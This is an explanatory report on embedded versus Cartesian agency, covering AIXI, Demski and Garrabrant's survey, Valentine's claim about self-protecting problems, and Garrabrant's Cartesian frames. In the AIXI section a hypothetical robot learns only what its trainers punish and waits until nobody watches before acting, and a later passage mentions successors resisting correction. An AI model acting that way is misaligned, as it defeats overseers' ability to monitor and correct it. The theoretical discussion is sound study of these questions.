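# Embedded and Cartesian problems, and why some problems resist being solved

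## Agents outside the world and agents inside it

Embedded agency is the study of agents that are physically part of the world they think about and act on. An agent here is anything that takes in information and picks actions in pursuit of a goal, including people, ants and some computer programs. Most mathematical theories of rational choice instead treat the agent as separate from the world, which they call the environment, and let the two exchange signals. Such an agent is called Cartesian, or dualistic.

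The distinction began as a technical concern about how to design artificial intelligence. Valentine (2026) applied it to everyday life, and to the question of why some problems seem to resist attempts to solve them, in *Irrationality is Socially Strategic*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

The post illustrates the difference with an entomologist and an ant, both trying to understand the same colony. The entomologist studies it from outside, so her mistakes don't affect the ants. The ant's own movements are part of what it is trying to understand, and its conclusions will change where it walks next. The entomologist is also cleverer than the ant, but the comparison doesn't depend on that, since a very clever ant would still be inside the colony.

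### Alexei and Emmy

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) is a survey written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety. The survey gives a fuller version of the two pictures, using two characters.

Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. The game is a mathematical function from sequences of button presses to sequences of pixels. Alexei is implausibly smart. He can hold in his head the whole of every game he might be playing, and he knows what each sequence of presses would do in each one. He can be unsure only about which game he is playing, and he may press a button just to find out. He never has to think about himself, because nothing in the game can alter his brain. He can treat himself as having no parts and no history.

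Emmy is playing real life, with no screen or controller. Alexei can poke the universe and see what happens, but in Demski and Garrabrant's phrase, "Emmy is the universe poking itself." The brain she plans with is part of the world she is planning about, and it runs on the same physics.

Most readers will recognise themselves in Emmy, which makes it awkward that the good theory is a theory of Alexei.

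### AIXI, a theory of Alexei

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter published that theory in 2000. He called his ideal agent AIXI. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that the name joins "AI" to the Greek letter ξ (xi), which stands for the probabilities the agent starts with.

The set-up is a long exchange of turns. At each step the agent sends out an action *a*. The environment sends back an observation *o* and a reward *r*, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. The agent does not know which environment it faces. At the present step, *k*, with the last step at *m*, it picks its action by this rule:

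$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \ldots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \ldots + r_m] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

It is easiest to read from the right.

- *q* is a computer program, and each program is one candidate for what the environment might be.
- *U* is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. *U*(*q*, *a*₁…*a*ₘ) is the output of program *q* when the agent's actions, from the first to the last, go in as input.
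- The condition under the last sum is a filter. It keeps only the programs whose output matches the observations and rewards *o*₁*r*₁…*o*ₘ*r*ₘ, meaning everything the agent has received so far plus one possible continuation up to step *m*. A program that would have produced a different past drops out for good.
- ℓ(*q*) is the length of the program in bits, and 2^(−ℓ(*q*)) is its weight. A ten-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024 and a twenty-bit program about one in a million, so simple worlds count for far more than complicated ones. Adding up the weights of the surviving programs gives the plausibility of that continuation.
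- [*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ] is the total reward the agent would collect in that continuation, from now to the end.
- Each sum over *o* and *r* averages over what the environment might send back at that step. Each "max" picks the best action at a later step, given what the agent will have seen by then.
- "arg max", on the far left, returns the action that leads to the highest value (a plain "max" would return the value itself). That action is *a*ₖ.

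The innermost sum derives from earlier work by Ray Solomonoff, who devised a way to predict any computable sequence by weighting programs according to their length. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) describes AIXI's version as Solomonoff's distribution with actions added.

In a toy example from *Bridge Collapse* (Bensinger, 2014), two machines called Alice and Everett trade bits. Alice is the agent, and Everett is everything else. Whatever one machine writes on its output tape appears on the other's input tape. Alice considers only four hypotheses about Everett, which are that it always outputs 0, always outputs 1, echoes Alice, or returns the opposite of whatever Alice sent. Each starts at 25%. Alice outputs a 1 and gets back a 1, which rules out "always 0" and "the opposite" and leaves "always 1" and "echo" at 50% each. If Alice's programmers have set it to maximise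 the 1s it receives, it will now output 1 forever, because a 1 brings back a 1 under both remaining hypotheses and finding out which is true would not get it any more 1s.

AIXI does the same with every possible program instead of four hypotheses, and it gives shorter programs more weight, whereas Alice weighted hers evenly. With so many hypotheses, finding out which one is true often does increase reward. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that an action that reduces uncertainty tends to raise later reward. AIXI's formula already counts later reward, so Hutter needed no extra rule to make it explore.

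Hutter proved that no other agent can earn more than AIXI in one environment without earning less in another. *From AGI to ASI* still uses AIXI as the upper limit of the Legg-Hutter score, a formal measure of intelligence. The score is an agent's expected reward across all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more heavily. The main limitation, which the paper also notes, is that neither AIXI nor the score can be computed.

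A familiar objection to AIXI is that it is uncomputable, and one could answer it by building approximations. The embedded objection is about where the formula puts the agent, and a better approximation would not change that.

### Where the separation enters

In the formula *U*(*q*, *a*₁…*a*ₘ), the program *q* takes in the agent's actions and outputs observations and rewards. The formula has no term for any contact between the agent and its environment outside these fixed channels. Bensinger's counterexample is a volcano, which harms a robot by melting it, not by sending discouraging data to its sensors. Similarly, a more realistic Everett could read Alice's bit and then do anything, including writing on Alice's work tape or crushing Alice.

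The later "max" signs also presuppose that at every step up to *m* the same agent will be there, its memory intact, choosing by the same rule. That rule, which maps everything seen so far to the next action, is the agent's policy. Hutter himself grants the point in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025), which calls AIXI a Cartesian dualist because its policy is fixed and nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite it. AIXI responds to events the way a player responds to a game that can't alter the player's brain.

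In the stock example of what could go wrong, a robot drops an anvil on its own head. Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, argues that a robot modelled on AIXI could learn in detail how its own circuits work, through sensors pointed at them, and would still predict that its future actions will follow from its present memories, whatever happens to the hardware that stores them. It would therefore lack the ordinary reason to keep the anvil off its head. In Bensinger's dialogue, a fictional defender of AIXI named Xia suggests having a human lower the robot's reward slightly whenever it starts to lift the anvil, and letting it generalise from there, since generalising is what Solomonoff's method does best. The reply is that the robot would then learn what its trainers will punish, which isn't the same as what will destroy it. Trainers can't warn it about dangers they haven't foreseen,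 and a robot that notices it is punished only when someone is near the button has a reason to wait until nobody is there before approaching a cliff edge.

A better objection than Xia's came from a commenter under Bensinger's earlier post, who pointed out that any learner, Cartesian or not, is in trouble in a world where a single mistake is fatal. A child can't learn about falling anvils by trial and error either. This seems right, and it means the anvil example proves less than it first appears to. But the child can see what an anvil does to somebody else and conclude that it would do the same to her, because she counts herself as the same kind of thing. *The Problem with AIXI* argues that the real defect is that AIXI has no way to place itself in the same class as other people, even though it can model their brains as well as anyone.

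AIXI considers every computable environment but is not itself computable, so no environment on its list can contain it. Demski and Garrabrant describe the agent as made of a more powerful sort of stuff than the world. This causes no problem while the world holds only one such agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that if the world contains a second AIXI, the environment the first one faces is not among its hypotheses, so theorems that assume the true environment is among them no longer apply. Theorists have proposed several repairs. Wyeth and Hutter think most highly of reflective AIXI, which still assumes unlimited computing power.

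*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter's own review of the field, uses "embedded" in a different sense. It describes AIXI as an agent "embedded" in an unknown environment, meaning only that the agent interacts with that environment, as Alexei does too.

### What Emmy lacks

Without a boundary between herself and the world, Emmy lacks four advantages that Alexei had automatically. Demski and Garrabrant link each missing advantage to a research area.

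Emmy has no function from actions to outcomes. "Arg max" means looking up what each action would bring and taking the best one, and Alexei can do this because his game is a table of actions and their outcomes. Emmy is part of the world she is choosing in. The action she ends up taking is one more fact about that world, and the other actions never happen, so it's unclear what she is comparing when she compares them. The world may also contain copies of her, or someone who predicts her well, and then it isn't obvious how much depends on one decision. **Decision theory**, in the sense used here, is the search for an account of choosing that works for an agent in Emmy's position. One of its open problems is how to reason about what would happen if you took option B when you can already prove that you will take option A.

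Emmy also can't fit an accurate model of the world in her head, since her head is a small part of it. This is a problem for Bayesian reasoning, the standard theory of learning from evidence, which starts with a list of possible worlds and rules out the ones that the evidence contradicts. Emmy can't store a complete description of even one world, so her list can't include the true one. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) formalizes this limit. An agent that runs as a process inside its environment has a finite number of possible internal states, which caps its capacity. An agent with ten bits of memory has 1,024 states, however much experience it gains. **Embedded world-models** is the study of how to make models small enough to fit inside the modeller and still good enough to act on. It also covers what Demski and Garrabrant call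 ontological crises, in which an agent finds that it framed its model, or even its goal, in terms that don't match the real world.

Emmy can also be changed, and she will make some of the changes on purpose. People can easily imagine a pill that erases memories, but Alice, in the two-machine model, cannot represent one, because its only hypotheses are about which bits will arrive on the input tape. Emmy can represent the pill, so unlike Alexei, she has to ask whether an improved version of herself, or something smarter that she builds to carry on her work, will still pursue what she wanted. **Robust delegation** deals with that question. The first agent has full control over what its successor will be, but the successor will be much more intelligent. The area includes corrigibility, which means getting a successor to permit corrections that its own goals give it reason to resist.

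Finally, Emmy has parts, which may work against each other. Suppose she wants to save the world and needs money to do it, so she assigns part of herself to making money. That part's goal now differs from hers, and it could come up with plans that look merely profitable but would wreck the world she meant to save. Such a part can also arise without her intending it, because a wide enough search for solutions can turn up one that is itself an agent with its own aims. **Subsystem alignment** is the problem of remaining a single agent when one's parts can have different goals.

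Demski and Garrabrant warn that the four areas overlap, and they treat them as aspects of one problem. For example, Emmy can improve herself only because she has parts to improve. A world much larger than she is also has room for copies of her, in which case she no longer has clean input and output channels. It would be surprising if anyone solved one of the four without making progress on the others.

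### Where the words come from

"Cartesian" comes from René Descartes, who argued in 1641 that he, meaning his mind, was "entirely and truly distinct from my body, and may exist without it." Bensinger borrowed the name for any model or procedure that treats the reasoner as separate from the physical universe. Such a reasoner can perceive physical processes and perhaps alter them, but no physical process is the reasoner. He left Descartes's hope of surviving the body out of the definition because an agent could be separate in this sense without being immortal. Hutter himself called the two-machine arrangement the cybernetic agent model, a name that implies no criticism.

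Bensinger's posts on the problem of naturalized induction appeared on LessWrong in late 2013 and early 2014 and drew heavily on the arguments of Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. *Naturalized Induction* (Bensinger, 2020), the page that now collects them, defines the goal as a workable method of reasoning that lets the reasoner treat itself as fully part of the world it reasons about. The posts focused on prediction, specifically on which hypotheses a machine could form about its own hardware and which were ruled out from the start.

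*Embedded Agents* introduced Alexei and Emmy in October 2018. It was the first in a series of illustrated posts by Demski and Garrabrant that later became the 2019 survey. Demski and Garrabrant widened the subject, making prediction one of four areas alongside choice, delegation and inner conflict. They also replaced the term "naturalized" with "embedded", and preferred "dualistic" for agents like Alexei. The rest of this report follows Valentine's post in pairing their "embedded" with Bensinger's "Cartesian".

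### From kinds of agent to kinds of problem

Taken strictly, the distinction is of little use for sorting people, because everyone is in Emmy's position rather than Alexei's. The entomologist is made of the same sort of matter as her ants, and her lamp warms their nest. So a person who learns that she is an embedded agent has not learned what makes her stubborn problem different from any other.

Bensinger wrote that there is a boundary between agent and environment, but that it is pragmatic and artificial, often fuzzy and liable to move. If people draw the boundary for a purpose, they can redraw it for each problem and ask whether it holds there. Valentine in effect does this by distinguishing problems that a person approaches as a Cartesian agent from problems that a person approaches as an embedded one. The same person can have both kinds on the same day.

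An entomologist studying how her ant colony divides its labour faces a Cartesian problem. Her beliefs and reasoning affect the colony only through the actions she chooses, such as moving the lamp or digging. When she tries to understand why she and her sister keep quarrelling, the problem is embedded, because its structure includes what she thinks about it. Her beliefs about her sister show in her voice before she has decided to do anything, and her sister responds to that voice. Her theory of the quarrel is therefore one of the things that keeps it going or ends it.

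She used the same brain for both problems, and very likely the same habits of careful observation. Valentine conjectures that the problems that resist being solved arise from people's solutions to problems like the evening one, and that problems like the morning one may be hard but won't resist being solved.

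## The claim that only embedded problems resist

LessWrong users call a field's most important problem its Hamming problem, after the mathematician Richard Hamming, who used to ask colleagues what the most important problem in their field was and then why they weren't working on it. In *Irrationality is Socially Strategic*, posted on 18 February 2026, Valentine proposes that the Hamming problem for the art of reasoning well is what to do about problems that resist being solved, especially bad reasoning that resists correction. One example is a clingy partner who gets clingier and more anxious when somebody points out the trouble with clinging, so the obvious remedy makes the problem worse.

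### The argument in five steps

Valentine doesn't number the steps of the argument, but they come out roughly like this.

1. Natural selection favours creatures that actually solve the problems that matter to them. So if a problem fights being solved, there must be a local incentive for it to be there.
2. The problem therefore stays because it is a necessary part of a solution to some other problem. Valentine calls it a *protected problem*.
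3. When people protect an objective problem (Valentine's other name for a Cartesian one), they know their reason for doing so.
4. So if people protect a problem and can't tell why, it is very probably part of a solution to an embedded problem.
5. For human beings, that embedded problem is nearly always a social one.

Valentine's opening premise is about problems that undo the attempts to solve them, so flaws that merely persist, with no incentive behind them, are not counterexamples. *Explanations for failures in designed and evolved systems* (Nesse, Labov and Madhavan, 2025) gives several such flaws. The windpipe and the gullet share an opening because evolution can only modify structures that already exist. All humans can get scurvy because random mutations disabled the gene for making vitamin C millions of years ago, when our ancestors ate so much fruit that they didn't need it. Vitamin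 C cures scurvy, and nothing about the disease undoes the cure.

The same article gives a stronger reason to doubt that evolution rewards solved problems. Nesse and colleagues explain that natural selection favours whatever spreads genes, often in ways that harm health and shorten life. A trait can therefore be a "solution" in the evolutionary sense and still leave its owner worse off, so the incentive that keeps a problem in place may do nothing for the person who has it.

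### Why nobody defends an optical illusion

Some problems come from a solution without being a necessary part of it, and Valentine's example is the optical illusion. Human vision evolved to deal with certain kinds of scene, and it can misfire on others. The misfiring is a side effect of something useful, but people don't protect it. If an illusion gets in their way, they correct for it as best they can. (Correcting means allowing for the error. Two equal planks may go on looking unequal after a carpenter has measured them, but she will cut by the ruler.)

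Valentine imagines a driver who does protect her distorted vision. She knows that it makes her driving dangerous, and she knows how to fix it and could. She decides not to because she would prefer to be worse off, not because the fix has any drawback. Hardly anyone behaves like this about their eyesight. When people seem to behave like this about something else, Valentine infers a payoff that they can't see.

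Valentine allows one exception. If every correction the driver knows of makes her situation worse, for instance because the only glasses that help give her blinding headaches, she will keep the distortion on purpose and can explain why. This differs from the puzzled procrastination that Valentine treats as the clue that something embedded lies behind a problem, where a person keeps meaning to deal with it and somehow never does.

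### Older versions of the idea

Therapists described the first two steps long before Valentine did. In his 1917 lecture *Ordinary Nervousness*, Sigmund Freud discussed a woman whose husband treats her brutally and who can neither leave him nor support herself. She falls ill with a neurosis, Freud's term for conditions such as hysteria and compulsions. Because she is ill, her husband has to spare her, she can get out of the house, and the doctor becomes her assistant. Freud expected treatment to have very little chance when such an outside gain is large and nothing in real life could replace it.

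Freud also noticed that the gain can come after the problem has begun. A workman loses his trade in an accident, gets a small insurance payment and learns to live by begging. A surgeon who cured him would take away his living, and he might not be able to go back to his old job. Freud called this a secondary advantage of illness, now usually known as secondary gain. In the post's summary, Valentine writes that resisting problems "arise from" solutions. That is too strong, because the workman's injury became part of a solution only afterwards. The example still fits the weaker statement in step 2, that the problem is *now* a necessary part of a solution, however it began.

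Freud told his audience not to underestimate what people gain from a neurosis in practice, but not to be too impressed by it in theory. He thought people mostly put up with a neurosis they couldn't have prevented and then make what they can of it. This reminded him of a cartoon in which a man on a camel meets a lion on a narrow mountain path, and the camel escapes the lion by jumping into the abyss with its rider. The cartoon is useful to remember when reading a post with "strategic" in its title.

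Ecker and Hulley (2008), in *Coherence Therapy*, have fewer reservations. According to their principle of symptom coherence, which they first published in 1996, a person produces a symptom because at least one unconscious, wordless understanding of the world makes it necessary, and stops producing it as soon as no such understanding is left. They call this understanding the pro-symptom position. The client's conscious and sincere wish to be rid of the symptom is the anti-symptom position.

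Ecker and Hulley's main case is Susan, a 36-year-old professional who had overeaten for twenty years. She knew all about dieting. When she was 16, her mother had told her that nobody would marry her unless she lost weight, and Susan's theory was that she overate because she refused to prove her family right. The theory had never changed how she ate. The therapist asked her to imagine being thin and putting up with her family's belief that they had won. Ecker and Hulley call this technique symptom deprivation, because imagining life without the symptom should reveal what it was preventing. Susan discovered a fear she hadn't thought of, that her family paid attention to her only because they worried about her and would forget about her if she fitted in. Her weight, which had seemed to be the problem, was part of her solution to the problem of getting some care from them.

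This account explains relapse, which Freud's lecture mostly doesn't. On this view, relaxation exercises for anxiety, or lists of a client's good qualities for low self-worth, counteract the symptom but leave the need for it in place, so the symptom can always come back. Ecker and Hulley also make an exception that Valentine doesn't, for symptoms that make sense but serve no purpose, such as a depression that expresses grief for an unmourned loss. Such a depression is a response to the loss, so if it proves stubborn, step 2 gives the wrong explanation. The evidence for this account comes largely from sessions reported by the people who devised the therapy. In Susan's session, the therapist was the first to describe her as "starving" for attention, which Ecker and Hulley concede was somewhat leading.

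In *The Real Reason People Won't Change*, the organisational psychologists Kegan and Lahey (2001) drew on 15 years with hundreds of managers and found a similar pattern in the workplace. In what they call immunity to change, a person sincerely wants to change but also has a hidden "competing commitment" that the change would threaten. *Our Thinking*, from Minds at Work, the organisation they founded, compares this to driving with one foot on the gas and the other on the brakes.

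Kegan and Lahey describe a manager, whom they call Tom, who complained that his staff didn't keep him informed. When they asked what he was doing to cause this, he admitted that he tended to "shoot the messenger". They then had him imagine listening calmly to bad news, and he realised he was afraid of hearing about a problem he couldn't fix, which his temper protected him from. The fear rested on what they call a big assumption, a belief so familiar that its owner takes it for fact. Tom assumed that if he heard about such problems, people would discover that he wasn't qualified for his job.

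Kegan and Lahey's most useful addition is that a big assumption can be wrong. John, the only person of colour on an executive team, used sarcasm to keep his colleagues at a distance. He realized he was afraid that getting too close to them would cut his ties to his own racial group. Then he considered an African-American manager in another department, who worked closely with mostly white colleagues and didn't seem to have given up any part of herself. John may have been guarding against a loss that was never going to happen. So the local incentive in step 1 needn't exist outside a person's head, as long as the person believes in it and has never checked. Kegan and Lahey changed identifying details and combined several people into one in some examples, so the cases are better as illustrations of the idea than as tests of it.

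Each of these writers explains why people can't see the reason. Freud attributed it to repression. Ecker and Hulley say the brain stores the lesson in implicit memory, which works without words or any sense of remembering. Kegan and Lahey say that competing commitments are embarrassing and that people mistake their big assumptions for reality. Valentine says other people can partly read our conscious thoughts, so in some social situations we are better off not having the thought at all.

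### The exact form of the claim

Valentine claims that every resisting problem is a necessary part of a solution to some embedded problem. In Susan's case, the resisting problem is her weight, and the embedded problem is how to get her family's attention. Her solution is to keep them worried, and her weight is a necessary part of it.

A problem can resist being solved without being embedded, and can even look thoroughly Cartesian. Susan's beliefs about a slice of cake don't change the calories in it, so it was reasonable for her to tackle her weight with facts about food.

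The implication also runs only from resistance to embedding, so plenty of embedded problems may be solved at once. The entomologist's quarrel with her sister might end with one apology. That wouldn't count against Valentine, who says in a comment under the post that being embedded doesn't always make truth-seeking a bad strategy. A theorem that mathematicians have failed to prove for a century wouldn't count against the claim either, because trying to prove it doesn't make it harder. A problem that undoes every attempt to solve it and has no embedded problem behind it would refute the claim. Such a case would be difficult to establish, because a defender can always reply that nobody has found the embedded problem yet.

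The other half of Valentine's conjecture, that objective problems don't resist, doesn't quite follow. If Susan's weight is an objective problem, it is one that resists. To reconcile the two halves, Valentine needs a further premise, that once a problem is part of an embedded solution, the person can no longer look at that problem from outside either. Valentine does seem to hold this, arguing that when people try to reason about such a problem, the social solution they are carrying out distorts what they perceive and conclude. Susan fits this description fairly well, since her own theory of her overeating was intelligent and sincere but left out what she feared most. The premise implies that nobody can tell whether a problem is embedded without knowing what else in the person's life depends on it.

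The first four steps give the general claim, and the fifth turns it into the stronger social claim in the post's title. Valentine argues for the fifth step on the grounds that people are always inside their social surroundings, and that for our ancestors a social failure could matter more than a physical one. This makes social problems a good place to look, but it doesn't rule out other kinds. Valentine grants that other kinds of embedded solution could produce protected problems too, and writes, "I don't have a solid logical argument here." Valentine relies on experience instead, and can think of hardly any protected problems that aren't social and finds that assuming a social cause works very well in practice.

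If protected problems hide their causes, as Valentine's theory says, the non-social ones would be hard to think of too, so the failure to think of exceptions is weak evidence that there are none. Even Susan's case is not purely social. She ate mostly in secret, and eating calmed her whether or not anybody noticed, although what it calmed was loneliness.

The general claim could be true even if the social one is false. But if the general claim is false, the social one is too, because a resisting problem with no embedded problem behind it has no social one behind it either.

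### Objective reasons that people don't see

The third step, that people who protect an objective problem know why, is the most open to doubt. It seems plausible for optical illusions because people can notice them and easily allow for them, but much less plausible for another fault of vision.

Amblyopia, or lazy eye, affects about 3–5% of people. *Perceptual learning with dichoptic attention tasks improves attentional modulation in V1* (Hou and Nicholas, 2022) describes how it can develop. If a child's eyes point in different directions, her brain prevents double vision by suppressing the input from one eye. Years of suppression leave that eye with poor vision, and the suppression is also a critical barrier to treatment. Amblyopia has the structure of a protected problem, because the weak eye is part of a solution to double vision, and that solution gets in the way of a cure. The problem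 exists for an objective reason, which the child doesn't know.

Hou and Nicholas then tried to reduce the suppression in 13 adults. Mirrors showed each eye a different picture, and the participants had to find and count striped patches shown to one eye while the other eye saw distractors. In 90% of the trials the targets went to the weak eye. The full training consisted of two-hour sessions about twice a week for two months. Suppression fell on average, and visual sharpness and depth perception improved. The people whose attention to the weak eye improved most, relative to the good eye, also tended to lose the most suppression. The study was small, and four participants didn't finish the training. Still, it's hard to see what a social payoff would add to the explanation.

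Valentine's post describes embedded problems as ones in which your models are a key feature of the problem's structure. Amblyopia doesn't fit that description, because nothing the child concludes about her eyes keeps the suppression in place. A defender of Valentine could call amblyopia embedded because the patient's own brain is part of the problem, but then every disorder of the brain would count as embedded, and the claim would be much less informative than it seemed.

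Anxiety and pain are milder cases. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, argues that the body's defences give many false alarms because a false alarm does little harm and a missed danger can be catastrophic. If using a defence does harm *C*, an unmet danger does harm *H*, and the defence fully prevents *H*, then it is best to respond whenever the chance of danger is greater than *C*/*H*. Suppose a fright does 1 unit of harm and a missed danger does 100. It is then best to respond to anything with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. Near that threshold, about 99 in every 100 frights are false alarms, even though the system is set correctly.

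The person having the frights sees only the 99 false alarms, and naturally concludes that something is wrong with her. *An evolutionary medicine perspective on pain and its disorders* (2019) points out that drugs which block pain, cough or anxiety often seem to do no harm, which makes the defences look even more excessive. But the example is limited, because if a pill can quiet the alarm, the problem doesn't strongly resist being solved. False alarms count against the premise that people know their objective reasons, but much less against the general claim about resistance.

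Valentine could answer that the premise was meant to cover only problems people handle by thinking, and that eye alignment and pain thresholds are bodily matters. That seems fair, but then step 4 has to change too, because someone who can't say why a problem persists would have to rule out a bodily cause before concluding that it is embedded. The difficulty also remains for problems that aren't bodily. On Ecker and Hulley's account of implicit memory, a person can act on an old lesson without knowing she learned it, and the lesson needn't involve anyone else. A man who was bitten by a dog at age two might spend his life taking a longer route to work that passes no dogs, without knowing why.

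How much this matters depends on how often people miss their objective reasons. Suppose there are 100 embedded and 100 objective protected problems, and people can't explain 80 of the embedded ones. If they also can't explain 10 of the objective ones, 80 of the 90 unexplained problems are embedded, or 89%. That roughly fits Valentine's claim that the chances are "extremely good". If people can't explain 50 of the objective ones, the figure drops to 62%. If they can't explain only one objective problem in ten, but objective problems are four times as common as embedded ones, it is 67%.

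These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have collected real ones. When we don't know why a problem persists, we can reasonably suspect that it is embedded, but we have to examine the problem to check.

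## Checking whether the solver is part of the problem

A person can start checking whether her problem is embedded by listing every way she affects it, intended or not. Each entry will be one of four kinds.

1. She affects the problem through actions she chooses, as when the entomologist moves her lamp.
2. Her beliefs or her attention leak out and reach the problem without any decision of hers. A teacher who suspects a pupil of cheating keeps glancing at him, and he notices.
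3. Her own machinery is part of the problem, meaning the brain, body or habits she is using to solve it.
4. Other agents act on a model of her, or reason so much like her that they might as well be copies.

If the list contains only actions the solver chose, the problem is Cartesian. Otherwise it is embedded, unless the solver can redraw the boundary to block every other route. For example, a poker player whose face gives away his hand can play online, where his opponents can't see him, but they can still model him from the way he bets.

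*Humans Are Embedded Agents Too*, a post on LessWrong, gives examples of the routes that people tend to leave off the list. The post argues that lying is hard because beliefs leak through side-channels that humans have evolved to watch. People often drink to lower their own inhibitions, so someone deciding whether to have a third drink is using a brain that the first two have altered. Many people also play mindless clicking games while part of them wishes they were working. The example for models is nuclear deterrence. Each side holds back because it expects the other to retaliate, so the peace depends on what both would do in a situation that neither expects to happen.

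A solver's copies can be ordinary people who reason the same way, as often happens in traffic. A driver stuck in a jam concludes that the back road must be empty, takes it, and finds it crowded with other drivers who reached the same conclusion.

### Following the arrows

A diagram helps in less obvious cases. *Bayesian Probability is for things that are Space-like Separated from You* (Garrabrant, 2018) describes the world as a network of dots joined by arrows, where each arrow means that one thing influences another. You are one of the dots. If a path of arrows leads from you to some fact, the fact is in your future and you control it, whether or not you want to. If a path leads from the fact to you, it is in your past and you observe it. If there is no path either way, the fact is space-like separated from you, a term from physics for events so far apart that not even light could travel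 between them in time.

"Past" and "future" here depend on what has affected the observer and have little to do with when it happened. One commenter objected that if someone flips a coin in front of him and covers it, the result is in his past and he still doesn't know it. Garrabrant would split this into two facts. The flip has affected the commenter, so he has observed it, but how the coin landed hasn't affected him at all and counts as separate.

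The diagram matters because the usual argument for Bayesian probability assumes that the facts stay the same whatever you believe about them. According to that argument, anyone who handles uncertainty in some other way could switch to probabilities and predict better, however the world turned out. Garrabrant's counterexample is the sentence "You assign probability less than 1/2 to this sentence." If you give it 30%, it is true and you should have gone higher, but if you give it 90%, it is false. Being more careful doesn't help, because whether the sentence is true depends on the probability you assign to it.

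The same commenter replied that his beliefs don't affect most things in his future, such as the date on which the Sun will engulf the Earth, or whether some other man will get lucky with a woman at a bar next Friday. He is right about both, and on Garrabrant's definition neither is in his future, since no path leads from him to either event. But Valentine's *Irrationality is Socially Strategic* uses almost the same bar scene as an example of embedding, because a man who assumes that a woman is probably interested in him will approach her differently, and that can help make it true. So the same question can be Cartesian for the commenter and embedded for the man at the bar.

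Garrabrant's diagram needs one change before it can sort the four routes, because it represents a whole person as a single dot. AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), a podcast episode, opens with a chess player whose guess about her opponent's next move influences her own move, which then influences the opponent's. Her guess is upstream of what she is guessing about, so with one dot per person, chess looks just like a quarrel. But her guess reaches the opponent only through the move she chooses. If her belief and her choice have separate dots, she can cover the choice and look for any other path from the belief to the opponent's move. There is no such path if she is playing a chess program, but there is one if she is playing a person across the table who can see her wince.

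An ordinary causal diagram also leaves out the link between copies, since no arrow runs from one driver's thinking to another's. Garrabrant says he means "logical time", the order in which one could compute things, rather than physical time. The dot can then stand for a piece of reasoning instead of a person. Every driver who reasons that way about the back road is downstream of it, and so is the traffic there.

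### The umbrella table

A causal diagram assumes that we already know which dot is the solver. Two years later Garrabrant proposed a formalism in which that is open to choice. Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, a set of lecture slides, defines a frame over a set *W* of possible worlds as a triple:

$$C = (A, E, \cdot), \qquad \cdot : A \times E \to W$$

*A* is the set of options for the agent and *E* the set of options for the environment. The dot is a rule that takes one of each and returns the world that results. A small frame fits in a table, with the agent picking the row and the environment picking the column:

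| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Takes umbrella | umbrella in rain | umbrella in sun |
| Leaves umbrella | no umbrella in rain | no umbrella in sun |

The agent can *ensure* something if it is true in every world of at least one row, and *prevent* it if it is false in every world of at least one row. She *controls* it if she can do both. In this table she controls whether she has an umbrella, but not whether it rains, because each row contains one rainy world and one sunny one. She can prevent getting wet by taking the umbrella, but she can't ensure it, because it might be sunny.

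The definition of observing makes no mention of eyes or sensors. She can observe whether it is raining if, for any two of her options, she also has an option that matches one of them when it rains and the other when it doesn't. In the table above she can't, because it has no row for "umbrella only if it rains". If she can look out of the window before she leaves, the table gains two rows:

| | Rain | Sun |
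|---|---|---|
| Takes umbrella only if it rains | umbrella in rain | no umbrella in sun |
| Takes umbrella only if it's sunny | no umbrella in rain | umbrella in sun |

Now she observes the rain. She also controls something new, which is whether her umbrella matches the weather.

Garrabrant proves that, as long as the environment has at least one option, an agent can never both control and observe the same thing. If she could both control and observe whether she takes her umbrella, she would need an option that amounts to "if I take it, leave it, and if I leave it, take it", and nothing she does can satisfy that. The sentence about probability 1/2 has the same problem. So whatever an agent observes in a frame must depend only on the column, not the row. The weather meets this condition, but her sister's mood at the end of a conversation depends partly on how she conducted the conversation,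 so in this strict sense she can't observe it, however closely she watches.

### The same worlds with a different agent

The four umbrella worlds don't determine who the agent is. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021), a paper for philosophers that shares its title with the slides, defines ways to move the boundary between agent and environment. *Internalizing* moves a choice from the environment into the agent. If we internalize the weather, the agent has four options and the environment has one. This agent controls both the umbrella and the rain, and can observe neither. *Externalizing* moves a choice from the agent into the environment. If we externalize the umbrella decision, the agent has one option, controls nothing and observes everything. We could also swap the table's rows and columns, which would make the weather the agent and the woman its environment.

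The boundary between an agent and its environment can sometimes sensibly be drawn in more than one place. For example, we can treat a whole company as the agent, or treat its sales department as the agent and its finance department as part of the environment. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that nearly all agents have many plausible boundaries, and that whether something counts as an agent depends on the frame we choose. The paper also cites a 2019 result by Jiang that a learning agent's best policy can depend on where the boundary is, so choosing a different boundary can change the resulting advice.

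Frames also supply a test for embedding, although their inventors don't use them for this. Garrabrant and colleagues treat two rows with identical entries as the same act, since it makes no difference which one the agent picks. Suppose we split each row according to what the agent believes while she acts. "Expects rain and takes umbrella" and "expects sun and takes umbrella" lead to the same worlds in every column, so they merge back into one row. Now take a woman whose partner has come home silent, and suppose the evening could go like this:

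| | He is tired | He is angry |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks he is angry, asks what's wrong | quarrel | quarrel |
| Thinks he is tired, asks what's wrong | quiet evening | they talk it over |

She says the same words in both rows, but her tone is sharper in the top one. The rows don't merge, so her belief is affecting the evening in some way other than through the act she chose.

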